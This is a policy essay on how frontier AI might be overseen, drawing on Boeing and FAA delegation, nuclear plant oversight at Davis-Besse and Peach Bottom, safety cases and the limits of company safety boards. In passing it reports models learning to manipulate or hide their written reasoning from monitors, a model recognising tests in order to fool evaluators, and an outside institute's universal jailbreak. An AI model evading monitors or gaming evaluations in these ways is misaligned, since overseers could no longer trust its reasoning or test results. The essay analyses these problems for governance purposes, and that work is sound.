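The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepts all 53 recommendations. Boeing had to carry out 44 of them, the FAA seven, and both together two. Most of the remedies therefore depended on the company whose safety culture the panel had criticised, although the FAA said it would track each one.

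### Tighter rules for delegation

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act kept delegation but changed it in several ways:

- The FAA must approve the individual employees who will act for it and give them advisers at the agency.
- Those employees can speak directly to the FAA, and a manufacturer can face a penalty for interfering with their work.
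- The agency cannot delegate findings about a new and critical design feature until it has reviewed the company's assumptions, including how pilots will respond.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot.

The last two rules would have covered MCAS almost exactly. They might have helped less with the door plug, which was adequately designed but failed because of careless work in the factory.

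The Act also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems (SMS), which are organised procedures for finding and reducing hazards. Boeing had already adopted one voluntarily. After the expert panel found that employees did not thoroughly understand it, the Senate Commerce Committee issued a statement calling for "a real SMS with teeth." The FAA finished its rule in 2024, more than three years after Congress required it.

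Congress later relaxed the Act's requirement that aircraft approved after December 2022 have a modern crew alerting system. Two new versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing and the airlines add other safety features across the MAX fleet. The FAA approved one of the two, the MAX 10, in October 2026, which triggered the new requirements (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The exemption may have been a sensible bargain, since pilots who fly several versions of the 737 benefit from similar cockpits. It also shows that a company as important as Boeing can seek relief from the legislature as well as from the regulator.

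### The production cap and Boeing's return to certification

After the door-plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in 2025 and backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. The cap put direct pressure on Boeing's revenue until the agency was satisfied with the company's work. In theory, Boeing's directors could have ordered the same slowdown, at the risk of losing orders to Airbus, but nothing public shows that the safety committee asked for one.

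The FAA also gradually returned Boeing's authority to certify individual aircraft. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Boeing lost this authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, after production problems. In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing's employees issue the certificates in alternating weeks with its own inspectors. After eight months of "comparable production quality findings," the FAA restored Boeing's full authority for both aircraft in July 2026.

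Alternating weeks was a clever test because both sets of inspectors checked aircraft from the same factories. But everyone at Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that the company's authority depended on them. The findings show that Boeing's employees can match the agency's inspectors when closely watched, and only continued checks will show whether they do so in an ordinary week. The FAA says it will keep inspecting and auditing Boeing's production. It must also complete an audit before Boeing can deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

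### Company boards and regulators that depend on company staff

The FAA's serious failure on the MAX doesn't show that a company board would have done better, although critics of government approval sometimes cite the case because the aircraft passed one of the world's most demanding regimes. Boeing's directors had the authority to question any engineer and delay the aircraft, but shareholders argued that they had not tried to find out whether it was safe. When the directors later created a safety committee, it too depended on information from inside the company.

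The FAA and Boeing's board thus had a similar problem with information, but different powers once they learned of a danger. The FAA could ground the MAX for 20 months, limit production and take back the authority it had delegated to Boeing, whether or not the company agreed. A committee of directors could recommend such steps, but the rest of the board could refuse, and shareholders could replace directors who cost them too much money.

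An AI agency would probably need to delegate some work to developers, because so many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The agency could let Heron's developer certify routine matters, such as whether staff had run every test, while the agency's own experts judged whether the filter was good enough. If the company made Heron more capable late in the review, it would have to tell everyone who had examined the earlier version. The company's engineers who act for the agency would also need to be able to call the agency without asking a manager first.

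## Nuclear power: licensing, plant review boards and industry inspection

An American nuclear reactor has almost every kind of oversight proposed for frontier AI. A federal agency licenses the reactor and keeps inspectors at the plant, the operator has a safety review board with outside experts, and an industry body sends its own inspectors. David Robinson, who left OpenAI's safety staff in October, wants AI laboratories to run this way. Yet at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, none of these reviewers noticed that acid was eating through the lid of the reactor.

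### The layers over a reactor

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 because the previous agency had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. A company needs an NRC licence to build and run a reactor. Its application includes a safety analysis, with a list of accidents the plant must survive and the calculated outcome of each. For example, the company assumes that the largest cooling pipe breaks, then shows that emergency pumps would keep the fuel below about 1,200°C. The licence also sets limits in advance, such as a rule that engineers must shut the reactor down if an emergency pump fails and they can't repair it within, say, 72 hours.

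The NRC's resident inspectors work at the plant full time. Most sites have at least two, and each normally stays no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. OpenAI's embedded assessors do a similar job, but they stay for weeks or months, and OpenAI decides what they may see.

Congress requires the NRC to consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of up to 15 outside experts, on applications for new reactors. The committee publishes its advice, which the commissioners may reject. A plant operator's own safety review board is the closest equivalent to an AI company's safety board. It typically includes senior managers and outside experts, and meets a few times a year to examine incidents, audits and proposed changes to the plant.

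| Reviewer | Who chooses its members | What it can stop | Who learns what it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | The president, with the Senate's consent | Building or running the reactor | Mostly the public |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | The NRC | Nothing | The public |
| Operator's safety review board | The operator | Usually nothing | The operator's senior managers |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body | The nuclear companies | Nothing | The operator, its insurer and, for ratings, other chief executives |

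An operator can change a plant without asking the NRC if the change stays within certain safety limits, and the operator is the first to judge whether it does. Southern California Edison used this rule for much of the work when it replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant. In January 2012 one of the new tubes leaked, and the plant never ran again. Arora (2013), a former San Onofre engineer, lists changes made there that seem substantial, including a different alloy and 377 extra tubes, in *Davis-Besse*, a complaint to the NRC about similar work planned at the Davis-Besse plant. Edison replied to such criticism that it had followed a well-tested process and had asked for approval where it needed to.

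The same question would arise whenever a developer retrained the imaginary model Heron after a regulator had approved it. If the developer decides which changes are minor, it has a reason to classify large ones as minor.

### Why the industry began inspecting itself

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months earlier. Operators there made the same mistake but caught it in time, and nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about it.

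A panel that President Carter set up after the Three Mile Island accident recommended an industry safety body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The companies founded INPO before the end of the year. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that they supported it because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each company's future depended on the worst operator in the country. Rees interviewed more than 100 people and described safety practices before the accident as appalling. He credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed.

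INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Some team members work at other companies' plants, so they know good practice and can take ideas back to their own plants. The team watches operators at work for about two weeks, then presents its findings to the company's chief executive. INPO also rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The ratings are confidential, but INPO's president has shared them with the industry's chief executives at private meetings. An executive whose plant did badly had to face peers whose own plants might close because of his mistakes. This pressure worked partly because most electricity companies had regional monopolies and did not compete. AI companies do compete, so members of their planned standards body may be less willing to disclose their failures to each other.

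INPO's ratings can affect what a nuclear company pays for insurance. Nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which made access to INPO's evaluations a condition of insurance and can charge more to cover a badly run plant. No insurer has a comparable stake in the safety of frontier AI.

Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it keeps people who live near a plant from learning its rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep secret some reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Industry inspection can also tempt a regulator to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself."

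American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO tracked this figure and pressed companies to reduce it. But the NRC was tightening its rules in the same years, so the trend does not show how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a body similar to INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, told reporters that this body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission also thought that the American Petroleum Institute could not set reliable safety standards while it was the oil industry's main lobbyist, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. The oil companies nevertheless put their new safety centre inside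 the institute. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation, and AI companies could separate safety oversight from lobbying in the same way.

### Peach Bottom

INPO had its hardest early test at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 its inspectors found that performance was declining and told the company's chief executive, James Everett. A year later they gave the plant a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to Everett that standards were "unacceptably low" and later met him privately. By late 1986 the rating had improved only to 4.

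The NRC was worried too. Its assessment criticised management's "defensive attitude", and its chairman met Everett that November, but the NRC's advice had no more effect than INPO's.

On 31 March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down its Peach Bottom plant because operators had been sleeping on shift. The NRC learned of this from six engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make the control room more professional. They had told the company's managers first, and went to the NRC when nothing improved.

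Pate described what had happened in a January 1988 letter to the directors of Philadelphia Electric, which Austin, a senior executive there, forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Nearly all the control-room operators had allegedly slept or stopped paying attention at some time. One witness described everyone in the control room being asleep at once, and others described video games and rubber-band fights. INPO had correctly found weak supervision years earlier, but it was the people working alongside the operators every shift who saw how bad things were.

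INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. In August 1987, Pate told a committee of the company's directors that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but that the changes were "not likely to be sustained." The next month, NRC chairman Lando Zech rebuked the executives and told them the plant would not restart soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO's inspectors returned and again rated the plant 5.

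In his January letter, Pate asked Philadelphia Electric to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned within weeks, and Everett retired early. The reactors stayed shut for about two years. Rees argues that INPO's private pressure relied on the NRC's power, and the sequence of events supports him. Philadelphia Electric had tolerated bad ratings for more than two years, but it could not restart the plant without the NRC's permission.

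Pate also warned against too many reviewers. The recovery plan added outside experts to the company's Nuclear Review Board, new advisers for a committee of directors, and extra staff to monitor the operators. He thought some of this was necessary, but that altogether it was "excessive" and would undermine the plant's managers, who might conclude that safety was no longer their job. An AI company that sets up every layer of the White House Accord could have the same problem if its engineers start leaving safety to the auditors.

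### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

The cooling water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The acid corrodes ordinary steel, so the reactor's thick steel lid has a thin stainless steel lining. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles passed through the lid, most of them to hold the rods that control the reactor's power. One nozzle cracked, and water leaked onto the outside of the lid, where the acid could reach the steel.

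In March 2002 workers repairing this nozzle saw it tip to one side. The acid had made a hole beside it about the size of an American football, through more than six inches of steel. Only the steel's lining, which was about three-eighths of an inch thick and not designed to hold pressure, still held back water at around 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lining might have lasted another two to 13 months of operation before bursting. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls the damage the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

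The plant's staff had seen signs of a leak for years. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, published in September 2002, lists many of them:

- Between November 1998 and February 2002, workers had to clean acid off the building's air coolers 28 times while the reactor was running.
- Acid clogged the filters on radiation monitors. Staff normally changed these once a month but at times had to do it every day.
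- In 1999 a laboratory found fine rust in the filters and concluded that it probably came from a very small steam leak.
- Inspectors found acid on the lid itself during the refuelling shutdowns of 1996, 1998 and 2000.

The operator, FirstEnergy, treated most of these as separate nuisances. In 2000 workers removed the lid-cleaning equipment after one day, although acid remained on the lid, and the plant restarted on schedule. The engineering budget fell by almost 60% after inflation between 1991 and 2001, and the number of engineers dropped from 218 to 123.

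### What the reviewers had missed

FirstEnergy's nuclear review board pointed out in 2001 that an active leak was fouling the air coolers. The plant's staff already knew that, and the board did not connect it with the lid. Lew Myers, chief operating officer of FirstEnergy's nuclear business, said at a meeting transcribed in NRC (2002) that the company did not usually bring the board to the plant during refuelling because everyone was too busy. But refuelling was the time to examine the lid, so the outside experts were absent when a visit would have been most useful.

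The plant's own independent safety engineers did no better. When FirstEnergy wanted to postpone work on the structure around the lid, the engineers asked whether it could be done sooner, but then agreed to the delay. An NRC official at the meeting concluded that even this group "had a production focus." FirstEnergy disbanded the group in 2000. The company's quality auditors praised the "aggressive cleaning" of the lid that year without looking at the lid or the videos of it.

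The NRC's senior resident inspector also learned in 2000 that there was acid on the lid. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor. His regional office regarded Davis-Besse as a good plant and was concentrating on plants it considered worse. The NRC had the legal access that AI reviewers lack, and an inspector at the plant, but nobody put the evidence together.

INPO is harder to judge because its evaluations are confidential. Outside reviewers, whom the NRC's task force did not name, had noted the history of leaks without recognising what it meant. After the discovery, INPO warned other companies that the underlying cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) reports that the public learned of this warning only because someone leaked it to the New York Times.

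*Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (Bergendahl, 2002) gave the NRC FirstEnergy's own analysis of the causes. A member of the company's nuclear review board and a senior representative of INPO had assessed management's part in them. Both knew the industry well, but their organisations had also failed to catch the problem. By contrast, the NRC's inspector general, who reports to Congress as well as to the commission, investigated the NRC.

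### Six more weeks

The NRC came close to ordering an earlier inspection for a different reason. In 2001 engineers at another plant found that nozzles had cracks running around them, which could make a nozzle break off and shoot out of the lid. In August the NRC asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By November all six other plants of Davis-Besse's type had found cracks. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

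On 16 November the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. According to the inspector general's report, which Arora attached to the 2013 complaint, an NRC manager then told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked what it could offer instead. The company proposed to shut down on 16 February, lower the reactor's temperature slightly and give its operators extra training.

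Between 12 and 16 NRC staff discussed the offer on 28 November and voted twice. In the first vote, three people favoured issuing the order instead of accepting the offer. The manager running the meeting then asked whether a nozzle break or another serious accident was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely, and the NRC let the plant run.

The wording of the question shifted the burden of proof from FirstEnergy to the staff. The draft order would have required the company to show that its nozzles were sound, whereas in the second vote staff needed a reason to expect an accident within weeks. Because the plant already had a licence, it would keep running unless the regulator acted. Regulators of an AI model already on sale would be in the same position.

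The deadline was also hard to defend. NRC staff had chosen 31 December because it gave companies time to arrange inspections, and the commissioners' advisers asked why the plant would be less safe in early January. The staff said the extension did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five principles for such decisions, and they did not write down their full reasons until a year later.

The inspector general, Hubert Bell, concluded that a wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had driven the decision "in large part." Meserve (2003), replying as chairman for all five commissioners, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading." He argued that staff had considered costs only after agreeing that the delay was safe, and that they had been right about the cracks. The inspection found only one crack running around a nozzle, which did not go all the way through. A member of Bell's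 office told the trade magazine ENR that the report had not accused staff of sacrificing public safety.

Meserve had a good point about the cracks, but the staff had assessed the wrong danger. One NRC engineer told Bell's investigators that corrosion of the lid "was not on the radar screen." In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear business admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections of the lid, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

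The NRC's legal power still mattered, because without the threat of an order FirstEnergy would not have inspected the nozzles even in February, and that inspection exposed the hole. The plant then stayed shut for two years while FirstEnergy replaced the lid and changed its management. The NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

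### Licensing deadlines and the dispute over independence

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to decide applications for new reactors and a year to decide applications to keep old ones running. If the NRC takes too long, the fees it can collect from the applicant are capped. The order also called for the commission's regulations to be rewritten by November 2026 and for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to do only what the law requires.

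The order blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors. Only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had started commercial operation, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Many Democrats also wanted faster decisions, and in 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress had passed a law directing the NRC to work more efficiently. But licensing is only part of the problem. Vogtle's reactors received their licences in 2012 and still opened about seven years late, at a cost of more than $30 billion.

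Three weeks after signing the order, Trump dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said his removal was illegal. The White House also began reviewing the NRC's major rules, as part of a wider effort to control independent agencies.

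That July, E&E News reported that an official from the administration's cost-cutting team had told the NRC's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the energy or defence departments had tested. Under another order signed in May, the energy department was to approve some test reactors itself, without an NRC licence.

The NRC has given high priority to work on the president's order. During a lapse in government funding, it posted a notice on its *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002* page, which concerns Davis-Besse, saying that it had stopped normal operations. It would continue essential safety work and "essential progress" on tasks under the order.

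Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a planned TerraPower reactor in Wyoming ahead of schedule. The NRC may have dropped needless steps or may be looking less closely, and one reactor that has yet to run is too little evidence to tell which. Critics such as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that officials who can lose their jobs will hesitate to refuse a licence. Supporters reply that an elected president should be able to direct the agency. The dispute matters for AI because a new licensing agency would probably be no better protected than the NRC, whose independence depended on a law that the president was willing to challenge.

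### The safety case

In Britain, a nuclear operator must produce a safety case for its plant. The operator starts from the claim that the plant is safe enough for a particular use, breaks this into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. The regulator looks for gaps. An American safety analysis serves much the same purpose, but the NRC specifies in advance more of the accidents to analyse and the methods to use.

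Heron's developer might claim that releasing the model would not significantly raise the risk of someone making a dangerous virus. It could support this with three smaller claims:

- The filter stops most requests for help with viruses.
- Monitoring catches most of the people who get past the filter.
- Thieves cannot easily copy the model and run it without either safeguard.

Suppose the filter misses 8% of attacks and monitoring misses 5%. If the two safeguards fail independently, only 0.4% of attacks get past both. But attackers who write in an unusual language might defeat both. In the worst case, every attack that monitoring misses would also get past the filter, so 5% would get past both. A reviewer should therefore ask how good each safeguard is and why the company expects them to fail independently.

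In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests requiring companies to submit a safety case before training a frontier model. It would describe the capabilities and risks the company expects, its security, and its plans for testing. At first, outside assessors could comment on the safety case, and later a regulator might have to approve the training run. Release could require a further approval. Governments could enforce the system by denying advanced chips to companies that refuse to take part. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would lose much of its appeal if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips.

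Like the FDA's check before a drug trial, a safety case before training would cover tests inside the company. But before a model is trained, nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do, so the company would have to set limits in advance, as a reactor licence does, and stop if a test showed that the model had exceeded them.

Nuclear engineers also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers have no similar records for deception or sabotage by their models. Even with good records, the safety argument at Davis-Besse failed. In 1993 the industry had told the NRC that staff would notice corrosion of a reactor's lid long before it became dangerous, and the NRC had agreed without checking how well plants carried out their inspections.

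A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the defence ministry had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish." BAE and the ministry had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had approved the work without properly reading the reports it was supposed to check.

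## The argument that a safety board is enough

QinetiQ and the NRC were outsiders, and both missed dangers that seem obvious in hindsight. An AI company with a good safety board could reasonably ask why it needs reviewers like them. The best version of this argument makes four claims:

1. Insiders know the model better than any outsider can. They trained it, have used it for months and can read every log.
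2. Outside members with a veto supply the independence that employees lack.
3. Those members will use the veto, because a disaster could bring lawsuits and ruin their reputations.
4. External review adds delay, leaks and political control, but finds little that the board would miss.

The last claim depends on the others. If board members have full information, are truly independent and have good reason to fear making a mistake, they should catch nearly every serious problem and leave little for anyone else to find.

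President Trump came close to this view when he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Among the companies, Meta comes closest. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. In his statement, Mark Zuckerberg rejects review before release, warns that the United States could lose its lead if a model is delayed "even by a month", and does not mention external audits. But he would give the government partly trained models and help from technical staff during training.

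The other four companies want more outside checking, so most of the companies that would gain from the argument that a safety board is enough don't make it. Anthropic asks for an agency that could block a release, and Microsoft proposed licences for models and data centres in 2023. Google wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wants states to require independent audits. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026) says that industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards rather than replace them. Companies may favour rules partly because rules also bind their competitors.

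### What insiders know

An engineer who has worked with Heron since April knows which tests the team skipped, how the model behaved before its last round of training, and whom to ask about an odd result. Auditors with four weeks and a list of approved contacts will learn only some of this.

A company's insiders may know its models better than anyone else does but still not understand them well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's large training runs are experiments and that its researchers are "sometimes surprised by their results." Training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, so researchers find it increasingly difficult to say how capable a model is. OpenAI has mainly checked a model's intentions by monitoring its written reasoning. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because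 models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down.

Insiders can also misjudge where the danger lies. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The attack came from tests that the monitors did not cover.

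Pachocki wants governments to turn companies' voluntary safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development." Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) reports that 1,386 employees of frontier companies also asked the US government to help gain time and strengthen oversight, in a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*.

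A defender of safety boards could reply that these insiders mainly want their competitors to slow down too, which is weak evidence about whether outside reviewers would find more flaws. This reply is partly right, but a safety board cannot make competitors slow down.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

How much a second reviewer finds depends on how good the reviewer is and on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose Heron has a serious flaw that the safety board has a 20% chance of missing, and the company hires equally good auditors. If the two groups' errors are independent, the auditors are no more likely to miss the flaw when the board has missed it, so the chance that both miss it is 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

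Statisticians measure how far errors go together with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same flaws. When each reviewer misses a flaw with probability *p*, both miss it with probability

p² + ρp(1−p).

The first term is the result for independent errors, and the second adds the effect of shared errors. With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12.

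| Correlation between their errors | Flaws that both miss, out of 100 | Chance that the auditors miss a flaw the board has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16 | 80% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% |

These probabilities are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how often safety boards or AI auditors miss flaws. But a board and an auditor who read the same company report probably make strongly correlated errors. If Heron's forty-page summary reports that the filter stopped 990 of 1,000 prompts, and a faulty script counted crashes as refusals, both readers will accept the wrong figure. If staff wrote every prompt in English, neither reader will see a failure in Portuguese. They might still disagree about whether 99% is good enough, so the correlation would be less than 1.

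Auditors who write their own attacks and run them on the model could catch both errors. Even if they are less skilled than the board's advisers, they could be more useful than more accurate auditors who share many of the board's blind spots. If the board misses 20% of flaws and the auditors independently miss 40%, the chance that a flaw gets past both is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, compared with 0.12 for the more accurate auditors. Outsiders may therefore find many flaws even if insiders know the model best.

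Stavros Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI's own staff had presumably looked for one too. One discovery cannot establish how often outsiders find flaws, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they find almost nothing.

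The company and outside evaluators would still share some errors. A model that recognises a standard test could fool the company, the auditors and a government laboratory. Evaluators also rely on the companies for access and sometimes for computing power, as Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes of METR. If the companies decide what every evaluator may see, all the evaluators are likely to miss whatever the companies withhold.

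Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If a board and an agency each object to 10 in 100 safe models, their objections are independent, and either can stop a release, together they will hold back 19 in 100. An auditor without a veto can't hold back safe models, but the company can also ignore its correct warnings.

### Independence from whom

A veto is much stronger than advice, which was all Axon's ethics board could give, but it works only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. In his lecture slides *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Gadinis (2026) argues that a company's legal form can give decisions to people committed to its mission but "never guarantees the choice" they make. He also points out that Anthropic's trust has never faced a serious test. But every new institution starts without a record, and Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had twice asked for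 a delay.

Other critics ask whom the outside members represent. A former general and a computer scientist may be fully independent of management, but nobody chose them to represent the people a bad release would harm. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. She quotes Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Altman may be right about that trade, but Austin objects that nobody elected him to make it. She cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. That support is strikingly high, although respondents gave up nothing by accepting an unspecified delay in a survey.

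*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that better appointments would not fully answer this objection, because people disagree about what the public interest requires and the public therefore needs a way to challenge a company's decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Beyond the Facade* is harsher. It describes AI ethics boards as a form of "participation-washing", in which companies invite criticism but keep complete control of the outcome.

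One alternative is a citizens' assembly, in which members of the public study a question and make recommendations. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists several recent efforts on AI, including one in Snohomish and a set of panels in Utah. An assembly could help decide how much risk is acceptable, for example whether the limit should be 20 successful attacks in 1,000 or two. It could leave auditors to measure whether Heron meets that limit, since members of the public could not easily tell whether Heron's filter works. A company could set up an assembly voluntarily, but it could also ignore the recommendations.

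### Whether fear of a disaster would make members act

The legal threat to AI companies is growing. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenager, and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. Gadinis thinks such verdicts make harm to users one of the central risks that directors must monitor. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), a guide for companies that adopt AI, adds that personal liability can arise before a company starts using an AI tool.

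Directors can meet their legal duty of oversight and still make a bad decision, because the duty, in Gadinis's summary, "requires attention without specifying conclusions." When Boeing's directors settled a case over their oversight, their insurers paid the settlement.

Damages are also a weaker deterrent when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Shareholders of a company worth $1 trillion stand to lose the same amount whether a release might do $1 trillion of harm or $20 trillion. A competitor's launch, by contrast, hurts the company this quarter. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over harm to a user, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

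Gadinis describes another case in which the prospect of being blamed or sued did not lead a company's leaders to take the more cautious course. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a user who was planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to notify the authorities, but its leaders only deactivated the account, because they did not consider the threat "credible and imminent." They were making a judgement under uncertainty, and most flagged users never hurt anyone. This user later carried out the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and OpenAI now faces seven lawsuits.

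### Delay and leaks

Officials already have more to fear from a bad approval than from a delay, and a new technology may make them even more cautious. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* quotes Henry Miller and David Henderson of the Hoover Institution, who warned in 2007, writing about the FDA, that "a regulator unfamiliar with a new technology is a fearful regulator."

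Delay is a bigger drawback in a field that moves this fast. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half of its attempts. At that rate, the newest models could handle tasks about seven times as long by the end of a ten-month review, the usual length at the FDA, and about a fifth longer by the end of a 30-day review.

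Nobody would want to buy a model after a ten-month wait, and companies defending their networks would be stuck with old tools. These figures are a reason to reject the FDA's timetable, but they don't rule out faster outside review. By Gadinis's account, METR examined unreleased models at four companies in a single month this spring. Fast progress is a problem for boards too. If Heron's board meets every three months, models' time horizons will grow by almost 80% between meetings.

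Leaks are a more manageable problem. Every extra person with access could reveal a trade secret or, much worse, help someone steal the model's weights. But a few auditors in a secure room, like the assessors at OpenAI, add little to the risk a company already faces from its own employees, some of whom will leave to work for competitors.

### Political control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The best argument against outside review is the danger of political control, and that argument became stronger in June 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president may fire a federal trade commissioner to advance his policies, despite a law limiting such removals. Wilf-Townsend (2026) concludes in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* that Congress can no longer create an independent federal agency for AI.

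A president could use an agency that isn't independent of the White House to punish or spare a company. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI systems, told Fortune (2026) she feared that government evaluation would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield." A president can also drop a check entirely. In May, President Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier order on AI review an hour beforehand because it might slow innovation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*.

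However, relying on company boards would not keep politics out. Austin recounts that in the weeks before the White House Accord, Trump warned that any company trying to hold AI back could face criminal and regulatory action. Directors who wanted to delay Heron would have to consider that threat as well as the lost revenue. An agency with a published standard might protect them, because they could point to a legal requirement.

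### Independent standards, with or without an agency

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, accepts much of the argument for company boards but rejects the conclusion that they are enough. He thinks companies already do most of the work of governing AI. Microsoft's internal reviewers, for example, have handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But companies cannot supply credibility, because "nobody independent checks that the process happened." He cites OpenAI's 2023 board, which was supposed to check the chief executive and collapsed when it tried. He proposes a written standard and a corps of auditors to check that each company follows it, without a new federal agency.

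He takes accounting as his model. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write standards, and ran it privately for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had to cut their ties to accounting firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards.

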